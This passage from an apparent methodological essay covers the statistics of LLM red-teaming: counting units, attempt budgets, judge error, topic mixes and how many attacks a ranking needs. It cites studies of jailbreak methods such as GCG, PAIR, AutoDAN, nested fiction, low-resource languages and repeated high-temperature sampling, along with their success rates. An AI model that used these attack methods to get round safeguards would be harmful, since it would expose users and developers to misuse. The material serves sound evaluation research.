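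Whether the team should correct for this depends on its claim. A claim about what these particular testers can do doesn't need a correction. If the claim is about how well the system would withstand attacks from other people with similar skills, the testers are a sample of those people, and ten testers who write four attacks each provide more information than two who write twenty each. Recording who wrote each attack takes little effort and lets the team check whether one person produced most of the successes.

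### Attacks built on earlier successes

Testers follow up on attacks that work. Suppose a tester writes ten attacks, two of which succeed, and then writes ten variations on each success. Fourteen of the twenty variations succeed. The row now shows 16 of 30, or 53%, with a Wilson interval of 36% to 70%. The first round alone was 2 of 10, with an interval of 6% to 51%.

A design effect would widen the interval but would not correct the 53%, which is the bigger problem. The tester chose the variations because the original attacks had worked, so the sample is weighted toward successful attacks and prompts similar to them. The team should report the two rounds separately. The first round gives the better estimate of how often a new attack of this kind succeeds. The follow-ups clearly show that blocking the original wording would not be enough, which the developer will also want to know.

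### A campaign is one trial

In an adaptive campaign, an expert sends a prompt, reads the answer, changes the approach based on that answer and tries again. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred such prompts has run one trial, because the prompts are neither independent nor alike. She thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her formulas in their own favour by counting each prompt as a separate trial.

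The difference is largest when the campaign fails. If the hundred prompts were independent, zero successes would give an upper bound of 3% on the success rate per prompt. If they count as a single campaign, the upper bound on the rate at which such campaigns succeed is 95%, which rules out very little.

A campaign that takes experts days counts as one trial, but it can be much more informative than a single prompt. Kaur assumes, for illustration, that a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed campaign would then divide the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Getting the same evidence from ordinary test prompts would take about 4,400 of them with no model failures, if an unsafe model failed on one in 1,000 and a safe one on one in 2,000. The calculation requires knowing both campaign success rates. Kaur suggests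 measuring the rate for unsafe models by running the same kind of campaign against a model known to be vulnerable, which she says almost no laboratory reports doing.

A second trial starts again from the beginning, with a different tester or random seed and nothing carried over. A colleague who has read the first tester's notes is continuing the first campaign. Automated attacks can break this rule in a less obvious way. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) explains that if two searches use the same stream of random numbers, and neither defence blocks or redirects the search, the second search repeats the first. An earlier version of that work had this flaw.

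For long conversations, as in Cisco's tests, it is safer to count each whole conversation as one attack. But if the tester uses what happened in one conversation to plan the next, all the conversations belong to one campaign.

### Four prompts out of 328

Kaur uses the Claude 2 model card, which Anthropic published in July 2023, as an example of an unclear unit. The example is historical and isn't evidence about current models. By Kaur's account, Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts, and four responses were judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If the unit is the prompt, the rate is 4 of 328, or 1.2%, with an exact interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

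But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. The numerator counts prompts, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. For one of the four prompts, it reports that the attack disrupted the model in about half the samples, which suggests that responses to the same prompt varied. Kaur concludes that the rate per response cannot be calculated.

If a prompt counted whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.2% to 1.2% of the total. Kaur prefers the rate per response because people who use a model receive responses. That is a good reason when the concern is ordinary use. But an attacker can try the same prompt again, and for an attacker with five tries, the rate per prompt is closer to the actual chance of success.

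### Which count a claim needs

Counting responses measures how reliably an attack works. Reliability matters most when the attacker gets only one chance, for example when an agent reads a planted email once. When the attacker can easily retry, a low success rate is less reassuring. If the role-play attack that succeeded in two of ten attempts has a true success rate of 20%, and attempts are independent, it has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten more attempts.

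Counting distinct attacks measures how widespread the system's weaknesses are. The claim "role-play works against this model" covers attacks the team never tried, so supporting it requires more distinct attacks. The four role-play attacks are a start, but running each a thousand times would still test only those four. A claim that certain topics are safe requires a count of goals, and a claim about determined attackers requires a count of campaigns.

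Comparisons between models on the same attacks are an exception. The grouping then makes the result more precise, so widening the interval by the design effect would adjust it in the wrong direction, as *Who Gets Named* points out. The comparison still covers only those attacks. If model B does better on two ideas out of four, more attempts at those four won't show how it would do on a fifth.

A team can report both counts in one line: "Three of four attacks succeeded at least once in ten attempts (8, 6, 2 and 0 successes)." Readers can then calculate the total, 16 successes in 40 attempts, and see that most came from two attacks. The team's log should already contain these numbers. A developer could still put the 40% of attempts that succeeded in the headline and the 75% of attacks in an appendix, so it is better to choose the main figure before testing.

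If the team has the budget, it can also repeat the whole exercise. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends reporting which requests the testers used, how they selected and combined the results, and how much the results varied between complete runs. If a report lacks that information, the paper advises treating differences as descriptive.

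## When two strata measure the same thing

Writing more unrelated attacks narrows the interval around a family's success rate, but that interval accounts only for chance variation. Suppose a team allows ten attempts for each role-play attack and one for each encoding attack, or writes most of its role-play attacks on easy topics, or uses a judge that misreads encoded answers. The families' rates will then differ even if the mechanisms are equally effective. Adding a thousand attacks written and judged in the same way would only make the estimate of that difference more precise.

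Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the true quantities behind the rates must be worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each observed rate must accurately measure its own quantity. To define that quantity, a team must specify what counts as success, which goals the attackers pursue and how often, what access and resources they have, and how several attempts at one goal combine into one verdict.

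In their medical example, comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would be incoherent, however many patients took part. A trial that measured three-year survival in both groups but missed more deaths in one group than in the other would be coherent but not valid.

### Attempt budgets

If each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, *K* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

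1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker succeeds 1% of the time with one try and 98% of the time with 392.

The 392 comes from a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues, who tested two jailbreak methods on a Llama 2 model and reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for their own method, Generation Exploitation. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the request. After 500 search steps, the researchers generated one response per request and judged it. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. It used 49 settings with eight responses each, or 392 responses per request, and a scoring model chose the most promising one for the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the 31% and the 89% measure different things. They suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 chances, using the strings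 from its intermediate steps.

To check how much of the advantage came from the settings themselves, they then drew 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests at each of the 49 settings. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 rose as the settings became more random. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it also gave some previously hopeless requests a small chance, and 49 tries are enough for many of those requests to succeed at least once.

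Retrying a plain request can rival a sophisticated attack. In one study, 83% of 160 plain requests to a Llama 2 model succeeded at least once when each was sent 50 times at a very random sampling setting. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods that Chu and colleagues tested reached 88% on that model with about 50 tries, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little.

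### From one budget to another

If two families had different attempt budgets and the team logged every attempt, it can recalculate both rates for the smaller budget. For an attack with *c* successes in *n* attempts, the chance that *K* of those attempts, drawn at random, include a success is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *K*) / C(*n*, *K*),

where C(*n*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* attempts from *n*. For the four role-play attacks with 8, 6, 2 and 0 successes in ten attempts, the average chance with three tries is 62.5%, which is the figure to compare with a family that had only three tries per attack. This works for repeated runs of a fixed attack, but not when the tester learns from each failure.

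Predicting a larger budget is harder, because it depends on how success is spread across the attacks. Each of the following invented families has an average success rate of 20% per attempt:

| Family | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attack works 20% of the time | 20% | 89% | 100% |
| Rates vary between attacks, following a Beta distribution | 20% | 58% | 82% |
| One attack in five always works, the rest never do | 20% | 20% | 20% |

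Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the Beta distribution to make such predictions. It has two parameters, α and β, and an average of α/(α + β). The middle row of the table has α = 0.4 and β = 1.6. Their method, SABER, has three steps:

1. Make *n* attempts at each harmful request and count the successes.
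2. Find the α and β that make those counts most likely.
3. Predict the share of requests that would succeed at least once in *N* attempts.

For large budgets, the share of requests that never succeed shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^−α. If *S* is the observed share with at least one success in *n* attempts, the prediction for *N* is therefore

1 − (1 − *S*) × (*n*/*N*)^α.

For the middle row, this turns the 58% at ten attempts into 83% at a hundred, close to the exact 82%. A low α means many requests have almost no chance of success, so the success rate rises more slowly with extra attempts.

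Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests with three attack methods, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Putting each request's observed rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* gave an error of 12 points, because this gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts a zero chance of ever succeeding.

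They also found that the better attack can depend on the number of attempts allowed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that randomly alters letters did worse on the first attempt than a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, but it had overtaken that model by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the success rates according to one judge were 93% for the random method and 75% for the trained model. A team therefore has to choose the number of attempts that matches the threat.

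SABER assumes independent attempts, and its fitted values apply only to one combination of attack method, model, judge and set of requests. Its average error rose to 2.9 points when Feng and colleagues fitted it to 40 requests. Four false-authority attacks would provide very little information about α, so a team with families that small should give every attack the same number of attempts from the start.

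### Different mixes of topics

Two families with equal budgets can still be tested on different goals. In this invented example, each family has 20 attacks, but most of family A's are on topics where the model's safeguards are weak, and most of family B's are on topics where they are strong.

| Topics | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Lightly guarded | 11 of 15 (73%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Heavily guarded | 0 of 5 (0%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
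| All attacks | 11 of 20 (55%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Both topic groups weighted equally | 37% | 50% |

Family A is 20 points ahead overall, but B has the higher rate in both groups of topics. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, happens because three quarters of A's attacks were on the easier targets.

Running more attacks in the same proportions would not help. Suppose the two mechanisms are equally effective, with true success rates of 75% on lightly guarded topics and 15% on heavily guarded ones. The mix of topics alone would give A an expected rate of 60% and B one of 30%. With 2,000 attacks per family, each rate would have an interval of about ±2 points, and the 30-point gap would look conclusive.

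Reweighting removes the effect of the topic mix. If each topic group gets half the weight, A's rate is (73% + 0%)/2, or 37%, and B's is (80% + 20%)/2, or 50%. A team that knows how often real attackers target each group could use those proportions instead. B leads in both groups, so it would stay ahead under any weights. If each family led in one group, the order could depend on the weights.

With cells this small, though, the new order is hardly more reliable than the old one. Each of the five attacks on lightly guarded topics now counts for ten points of B's rate, so one different result would cut it from 50% to 40%. If the two families had the same true rates of 75% and 15%, the gap between their reweighted rates would still have a standard deviation of about 14 points, and the observed gap is 13. The table therefore gives no good reason to prefer either mechanism. Reweighting is impossible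 when a family has no attacks on a topic.

Comparisons between topics have a related problem. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that evaluators rarely try to match the difficulty of requests across topics, so a model might face easy requests on adult content and much harder ones on hate speech. The comparison makes sense if the requests on each topic represent what people send to a deployed system. It then shows which topic the system misbehaves on most often in use, but not that the system is inherently weaker on that topic.

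Some requests may not be harmful. In the evaluation by Chu and colleagues, jailbreaks about political activities succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in that category with the policy and found that complying would clearly break it for one request, was borderline for seven and was clearly allowed for two. Several requests asked whether the model could do something forbidden but didn't give it enough detail to do it. Because so few of the requests clearly called for a violation, the high success rate on that topic is weak evidence about the models' safety.

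### How much difficulty varies

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each test-taker. In a safety benchmark, the test-takers are AI models, the questions are requests, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The usual version is

P(safe response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the model's safety, *b* is the request's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, explain that a request is difficult if even relatively safe models tend to answer it unsafely. Discrimination is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

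A model with *θ* = 1 answers a request with *a* = 1 unsafely 12% of the time if the request's difficulty is −1, and 73% of the time if it is 2. Two attack families built on those requests would have very different rates of unsafe answers even if neither mechanism had any effect.

When two requests differ in discrimination, the one that one model answers unsafely more often can be the one that another model answers unsafely less often. Suppose both requests have a difficulty of 0, but the first has a discrimination of 2 and the second has a discrimination of 0.5. A model with *θ* = 1 answers the first unsafely 12% of the time and the second 38% of the time. A less safe model with *θ* = −1 answers the first unsafely 88% of the time and the second 62% of the time.

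Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the same equation to 192 models and eight benchmarks with more than 5,000 requests. Within every benchmark, the most discriminating requests were roughly ten times as discriminating as the least, and a simpler version that assumed equal discrimination fitted worse on all eight. Many requests did little to separate the models because nearly all the models passed them or nearly all failed them. Spagliardi and colleagues found the same problem on a benchmark of human-written attacks, where 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time.

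Benchmarks can also measure different things. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three underlying abilities, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. A model can be strong in one and weak in another, so a gap between two topics may reflect two separate abilities. But the names are interpretations. The two benchmarks that define contextual harm are the only two of the eight they scored by string matching, so this shared scoring method may explain part of the pattern.

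A red team with two models and sixty new attacks can't fit these equations, because the estimates need many models. Even with large groups of models, the fits were unstable until Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added priors. In their summary, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, they also warn that future models will need new calibration. But a small team can send its goals as plain requests to a few other models and note which requests they readily answer. It should rate the plain requests, not the finished attacks, because an attack's difficulty includes the effect of its mechanism. Adjusting for that difficulty would remove the difference the team wants to measure.

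### Judge errors that favour one family

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it counts as successes. If the true success rate is *a*, the expected observed rate is

TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

Suppose two attack families both have a true success rate of 20%, and the judge catches 90% of real successes in each. In the first family, the judge mistakes 2% of failures for successes, so the expected measured rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.02 × 80% = 19.6%. In the second, it mistakes 15%, so the expected measured rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.15 × 80% = 30%. The second family appears about 50% more successful, and running more attacks would not close the gap.

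A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make their success rates look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the observed rates are 46% and 60%. The judge's errors are mostly missed successes on the first system and mostly failures counted as successes on the second.

There are good reasons to expect a judge's errors to differ between families. Strings of nonsense characters can make a model produce rambling text that a judge mistakes for compliance. A model may also have its own way of declining. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study that used two judges, one rule-based and the other ChatGPT. Both often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. The rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and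 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

False positives matter most when attacks rarely work. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compares six judges, reports their false positive rates separately because these errors directly inflate the success rate. If the true success rate is 1% and a judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, the measured rate would be about 3%, and more than two thirds of the recorded successes would be mistakes. The problem grows with the number of attempts. At the same false positive rate, if errors are independent, 50 failed attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one false success.

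A team that knows both error rates can reverse the formula:

*a* = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the family with a measured rate of 30%, this gives (0.30 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15), or 20%. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (2026) applies this correction to attacks on a model that takes speech as input. A person checked 120 responses, and the corrected success rate was 87%, up from 77%, with an approximate range of 83% to 95%. But the attack had actually failed in only 21 of the 120 responses, and the judge marked two of those as successes, so the FPR is 9.5%, with a Wilson interval from 3% to 29%. The paper also limits the correction to the condition that the person checked, so a team would need a separate sample for each family.

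An advantage of small red-team sets is that people can check every response. Two people could read all sixty responses in the invented set in about a day. They would judge each response against a written definition of success without being told its family or model, though some responses may reveal them.

### The same responses under different judges

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, from a group at the University of Oldenburg, tests how much the choice of judge matters. The researchers ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests, giving 150 cases per attack. They used three judges. The first counted any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third was the language model Qwen3, which scored whether a response refused and how specific and convincing it was.

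| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 144 | 94 | 4 |
| PAIR | 137 | 69 | 31 |
| Repeated rewriting | 132 | 23 | 34 |
| Added characters (GCG) | 99 | 32 | 40 |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 99 | 0 | 56 |
| Genetic search (AutoDAN) | 95 | 10 | 55 |
| Persuasion | 93 | 10 | 79 |
| Harmful examples in the prompt | 21 | 2 | 23 |

Attacks in low-resource languages, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, ranked first under two judges and last under Qwen3. The researchers read 50 final responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal, but it doesn't help the attacker. In the invented set, a judge that looked only for refusals could easily have scored translation 3 of 3 instead of 0 of 3.

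The judges differ in more than strictness. Nested fiction had no successes under the classifier but 56 under Qwen3, while PAIR did better under the classifier. Nobody labelled the responses independently, so it is unclear which judge was right. Qwen3 also helped write or guide the persuasion and PAIR attacks, and persuasion came first when Qwen3 was the judge.

In a follow-up on Llama 2, the success rate depended on both the response budget and the judge. The model had refused all 50 plain requests when asked once. When the researchers collected 100 responses per request, the success rate was 100% by the refusal-phrase rule and 50% by Qwen3. One researcher's informal reading put it at about 42%. In another test, on Vicuna, rewriting had a success rate of 64% and nested fiction 32% under the original budgets. When both had five responses per request, the rates were 16% for rewriting and 66%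 for nested fiction. That change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

Many red-teamers don't define success themselves. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Five developed their own definition of harm, 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the judging model, and 23 gave none. Some judges in these papers count any response that isn't a refusal as a success, while others count only output that could plausibly cause harm.

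Wan and colleagues then applied eight judges to the same 2,080 responses, from two attacks on two Llama models. For GCG, one person's labels put the success rates at nearly the same level, 4.2% on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3. One classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, and OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The classifier had missed many successful requests for misinformation, and the moderation tool had flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. A researcher using only one of these judges could therefore have declared either model safer, depending on the judge. Wan and colleagues treat the person's labels as a reference point, not as the truth.

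In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) show how automated scanners' errors vary by attack category. They ran 25 categories from Garak, an open-source scanner, against three models. They judged about 23,000 responses twice, once with Garak's default judges, most of which follow simple rules, and once with a language model. The two judgments differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories, and on more than half in six.

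A second language model then checked the verdicts in those 22 categories. By its standard, the default judges were 72% accurate and the first language model was 89% accurate. The first model's accuracy ranged from 60% to 100% across categories, and the default judges were more accurate than it in four of them. Erez and colleagues estimate that a reported success rate could be off by as much as 33 percentage points, assuming all of a judge's errors go in the same direction.

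The checker's errors were also uneven across categories. It agreed with a person on 93% of 200 responses, but seven of its ten false positives came from two categories, encoding and terminal control codes. A team that relied on it would probably overrate those categories.

### Comparisons that hold up

Using the same judge for every method helps only if its errors are similar for each one, which Chouldechova and colleagues dispute. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which introduces a jailbreak method, defends its comparisons by noting that every method used the same judge and that the gaps exceeded the judge's estimated error of ±2.5 percentage points. The size of the gaps is a better argument, but the judge can overestimate one rate and underestimate the other, so a gap should exceed 5 points. The 29-point drop when a model's developers add protection is well above this threshold, but the paper's smallest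 gap, 3.4 points, is below it.

A team can work out how large a gap between two observed rates must be to rule out judge error reversing their order. Suppose a hand check suggests that the judge's TPR is between 0.8 and 1 and its FPR between 0 and 0.15 for every family. An observed rate of 70% then implies a true rate of at least 65%, and an observed rate of 20% implies a true rate of at most 25%, so judge error cannot have reversed their order. But observed rates of 30% and 19.6% could come from true rates of 18% and 24.5%, so judge error could have reversed theirs.

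Wan and colleagues found one comparison that is safe to make. They tested GCG and a method that disables a model's refusals from the inside on the same 520 requests, with one response per request. All eight judges scored the second method higher, by 58 to 91 points depending on the judge and model. The second method is clearly ahead, though the exact size of its lead is uncertain.

For smaller gaps, the team needs to check the judge in each stratum. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* proposes a statistical model that uses verdicts from people and AI judges to estimate the judge's bias and answer the main question at the same time. To compare families, the team would have to let the judge's bias vary by family, since a single correction for the whole set would not remove the difference in bias between them.

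Two strata can measure the same thing even if their procedures differ. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of toxic speech in English and French, where measurement requires one definition but a different method for each language. Likewise, a Zulu speaker may judge a Zulu response better than the English-language judge that scored the rest of the set.

Comparing two models on the same attacks, with equal budgets and hand-checked verdicts, meets both conditions for those attacks. So does comparing a model before and after a fix, provided the developer has not trained it on the test attacks. Comparing two families can also meet them if the team pursues the same goals through both. In the invented set, the comparison of models A and B qualifies once people have checked the verdicts. The six families don't qualify, because their goals differ and because gradual escalation gave the attacker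 several messages per attempt while the other families gave one.

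## How many attacks a ranking needs

Even if the team had matched the goals, attempt budgets and judging across all six families, chance could still explain the order in the table, because false authority has only four attacks and translation only three.

### Chance at both ends of the table

If every family has the same true success rate of 28%, a family of three attacks will have no successes 37% of the time, and a family of four will have an observed rate of 50% or more 32% of the time. A family of twenty will reach 50% or more 3% of the time and will almost never have an observed rate of 0%.

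Small families therefore tend to rank highest and lowest even if no mechanism is better than another. In 53% of sets like this one, at least one of the two smallest families would have a rate of 0%, and in 45% at least one would have a rate of 50% or more. The team found a gap of exactly 50 percentage points between the highest and lowest rates across all six families, and a gap at least that large would appear in roughly four sets out of ten.

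*All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading* (Gelman and Price, 1999) describes the same pattern in maps of disease or pollution by county. Counties with little data have a disproportionate share of the very high and very low observed rates. Adjusting for the noise can cause the opposite problem, with the highest adjusted rates in the counties with the most data. This also happened in the invented set, where a strong prior moved hidden instructions ahead of the much smaller false-authority family.

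### Testing for any difference

A chi-squared test checks whether the families differ by more than chance would explain, without singling out a pair. It compares each family's successes and failures with the numbers expected at the overall rate:

χ² = the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected over all twelve counts.

Encoded text, for example, had 1 success, compared with 2.83 expected from the overall rate, so it contributes (1 − 2.83)²/2.83, or 1.2. The total is about 5.3, which with six families (5 degrees of freedom) gives a p-value of about 0.38. This is the probability of a total at least that large if all six true rates were equal, so the set contains no good evidence that the rates differ.

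The 0.38 comes from a smooth curve that is accurate only when the expected counts are large. A common rule of thumb is that most of them should be at least 5. Here seven of the twelve are lower, and translation's expected number of successes is 0.85. A permutation test avoids the approximation:

1. Write the sixty verdicts, 17 successes and 43 failures, on cards and shuffle them.
2. Deal the cards into piles of 4, 7, 16, 20, 10 and 3.
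3. Calculate χ² for the piles.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The p-value is the share of deals with a total at least as large as the team's.

An exact test covers every possible way to place the 17 successes instead of a random selection. There are about 390 trillion placements, although software can group those that produce the same table. The average total over all placements is 5.1, so 5.3 is an ordinary result for families that don't differ.

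Fisher's exact test does the same for a single pair. It gives a p-value of 0.43 for false authority against translation. With four attacks in one family and three in the other, the p-value can fall below 0.05 only if every attack in one family succeeds and every attack in the other fails. With three attacks in each family, the p-value can't fall below 0.05, because even 3 of 3 against 0 of 3 gives 0.10.

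None of this shows that the six mechanisms are equally effective. If hidden instructions truly worked 40% of the time and role-play 25%, a test comparing the set's 16 hidden-instruction attacks with its 20 role-play attacks would detect the difference only about one time in six.

### Attacks needed per family

The chance of detecting a real difference is called power, and researchers usually plan for 80%. For two families with true rates *p₁* and *p₂*, tested at the 5% level, the number of attacks needed in each is about

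(1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)) / (*p₁* − *p₂*)².

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For rates of 25% and 40%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.24)/0.0225, or about 150 attacks per family. The last column of the table applies a stricter threshold for a team that compares all six families with one another.

| True rates | Attacks per family, one planned comparison | Attacks per family, all fifteen pairs |
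|---|---|---|
| 25% and 30% | 1,250 | 2,270 |
| 25% and 40% | 150 | 270 |
| 25% and 50% | 55 | 100 |
| 25% and 75% | 12 | 22 |

The formula is approximate, and an exact test needs a few more attacks in the bottom row. Distinguishing a 1% success rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 attacks per family, so people writing attacks by hand usually can't write enough to rank mechanisms against a well-defended model.

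These numbers apply to unrelated attacks. If the attacks come from templates and the design effect is 1.9, the 150 becomes 285. A team can save some work by pursuing the same goals through both mechanisms and comparing the results goal by goal. If the two verdicts on a goal have a correlation of 0.3, about 105 goals are enough to distinguish 25% from 40%.

The same arithmetic applies to release rules such as Conley and Chang's limit of a three-point rise in a technique's success rate. Suppose a technique works 10% of the time and each version of the model is tested on 100 fresh prompts. A version that was no weaker than the last would still exceed the limit about one time in five.

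### Fifteen pairs

If the six families are large and equally effective, and the team tests each of the fifteen pairs at the 5% level, it has about a 37% chance of finding at least one false difference. The chance would be 54% if the tests were independent, but they overlap because each family appears in five of them. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a difference is significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/15, or 0.0033.

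No result could show a difference between false authority and translation at that threshold, because the lowest p-value possible for those two families is 0.029. Two families of equal size would need at least six attacks each to reach the threshold, even if every attack succeeded in one family and failed in the other. Ranking six families properly, when neighbouring families might have success rates of 25% and 40%, would take about 1,600 attacks rather than the sixty the team wrote.

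A team that cares about one comparison can avoid most of these additional attacks by naming the comparison before testing. It then needs the smaller numbers of attacks in the table, and only for two families.

### Labels chosen after the results

Counting the pairs in the published table understates the problem if the team tried other groupings first. Suppose the team also sorted the attacks by length, politeness, tester and seven other yes-or-no features, none of which matters. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false finding.

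Even a large subgroup can give a misleading result if researchers choose it after seeing the data. The ISIS-2 Collaborative Group (1988), in *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither*, tested treatments in 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. Over five weeks, 9.4% of those on aspirin died of vascular causes, compared with 11.8% of those without it. When the researchers split the patients by star sign, aspirin appeared slightly harmful for Geminis and Libras and strongly beneficial for everyone else. The Gemini and Libra group had well over two thousand patients, but there are 66 ways to pick two signs out of twelve, so some pair was likely to look bad.

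A finding about "attacks that mention a deadline" would sound plausible, unlike one about star signs, and readers could not tell from the table whether the team had chosen the deadline category in advance. *Reporting of Subgroup Analyses in Clinical Trials* (Wang, Lagakos and colleagues, 2007) reported the same problem in a leading medical journal. Of 97 trial reports, 59 included subgroup analyses, and in about two thirds of those 59 it was unclear whether the researchers had planned the analyses in advance.

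They also warn against inferring a difference between subgroups from separate tests in each. If model B did significantly better than model A on hidden instructions but not on role-play, the team could not conclude that B's advantage was specific to hidden instructions, because role-play might have had too few informative attacks to show a difference. The team would have to test directly whether the advantage differs between the two families. Statisticians call this a test of interaction, and it usually needs far more data than either separate test.

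### The success rate of the top family

The top-ranked family probably got there partly by luck, so its observed rate tends to be higher than its true rate. If all six invented families had a true rate of 28%, the highest observed rate would average about 52%, slightly above the 50% observed for false authority.

Reporting only statistically significant gaps makes the exaggeration worse in small families. With 20 role-play attacks and 16 using hidden instructions, the observed gap has to be at least about 31 points to be significant. A true gap of 15 points could therefore be reported as a finding only if the observed gap were at least twice as large.

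The team can solve this problem by writing twenty new false-authority attacks and estimating the rate from those alone. Including the four attacks that drew its attention to the family would bias the new estimate, because their results were partly luck.

### Ranks with their uncertainty

Schools and hospitals have long been ranked on noisy rates. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) argued in *League Tables and Their Limitations* that such comparisons should adjust for pupils' earlier attainment or patients' condition. Even with these adjustments, they found the ranks too uncertain to separate many institutions.

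A report can state that uncertainty by giving each family a range of possible ranks. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2024) develop a method for this in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighbourhoods and Academic Achievement across Countries*. Its basic form compares every pair of families and corrects for the number of comparisons. A family's best possible rank is one plus the number of families significantly above it, and its worst is the total number of families minus the number significantly below it.

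In the invented set, the smallest of the fifteen p-values is 0.18, for false authority against encoded text. No family is significantly above or below another, so each could have any rank from 1 to 6. If a larger test showed that false authority was significantly above encoded text and translation, but found no other significant differences, false authority could rank from 1 to 4 and the other two from 2 to 6. A developer could use that result even without a full ranking.

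Mogstad and colleagues tried their method on two published rankings. The conclusions about which countries' pupils do best and worst at reading, mathematics and science mostly held up, but several well-known findings about which American neighbourhoods offer children the best chance of rising out of poverty did not. The width of the ranges depends on the sample sizes and on how far apart the true values are, so a ranking of mechanisms can be reliable at the top and bottom but useless in the middle.

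### Why sixty attacks can order two models

The same sixty attacks do support a ranking of models A and B. Eight attacks succeeded against both models and 43 against neither, and these 51 can't show which model is safer. The other nine all succeeded against A alone. If the two models were equally vulnerable, each of those nine would have been as likely to succeed only on B, like the toss of a coin. The chance of all nine falling the same way is

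2 × (1/2)⁹ = 0.004.

This is the exact version of McNemar's test for paired results. If each model had faced a different set of sixty attacks, with the same totals of 17 and 8, Fisher's test would have given a p-value of 0.07. Pairing makes the comparison more precise because an unusually strong or weak attack affects both models.

The observed difference is 15 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from 6 to 24. But the result is fairly sensitive to single attacks. The p-value would be 0.02 if one additional attack had succeeded on B alone and 0.07 if two had. Each attack ran only once, and the models' responses are partly random, so the team should repeat at least the nine decisive attacks, along with some that failed on both models.

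The conclusion covers these sixty attacks, each attempted once, with these versions and settings and this definition of success. It extends to other attacks only if the sixty are varied enough. If the nine decisive attacks are variations on two ideas, they provide closer to two independent observations than nine.

The way the team developed the attacks also affects the comparison. If the testers refined the attacks against model A and then ran them on B, the attacks would be adapted to A's weaknesses. The team might then find no attacks that work only on B, even if B had just as many weaknesses. The replayed attacks in the hijacking competition had a similar bias. The team could avoid it by writing the attacks without access to either model, or by putting equal effort into attacking each.

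A different protocol can also reverse a ranking, as Cisco's tests showed. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives another example. Amazon's Nova Micro did worse than the non-reasoning Grok 4.1 Fast on single prompts (64.9% vs. 34.1%) but far better in conversations (30.9% vs. 88.3%). Both gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

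### Rankings in published red-team work

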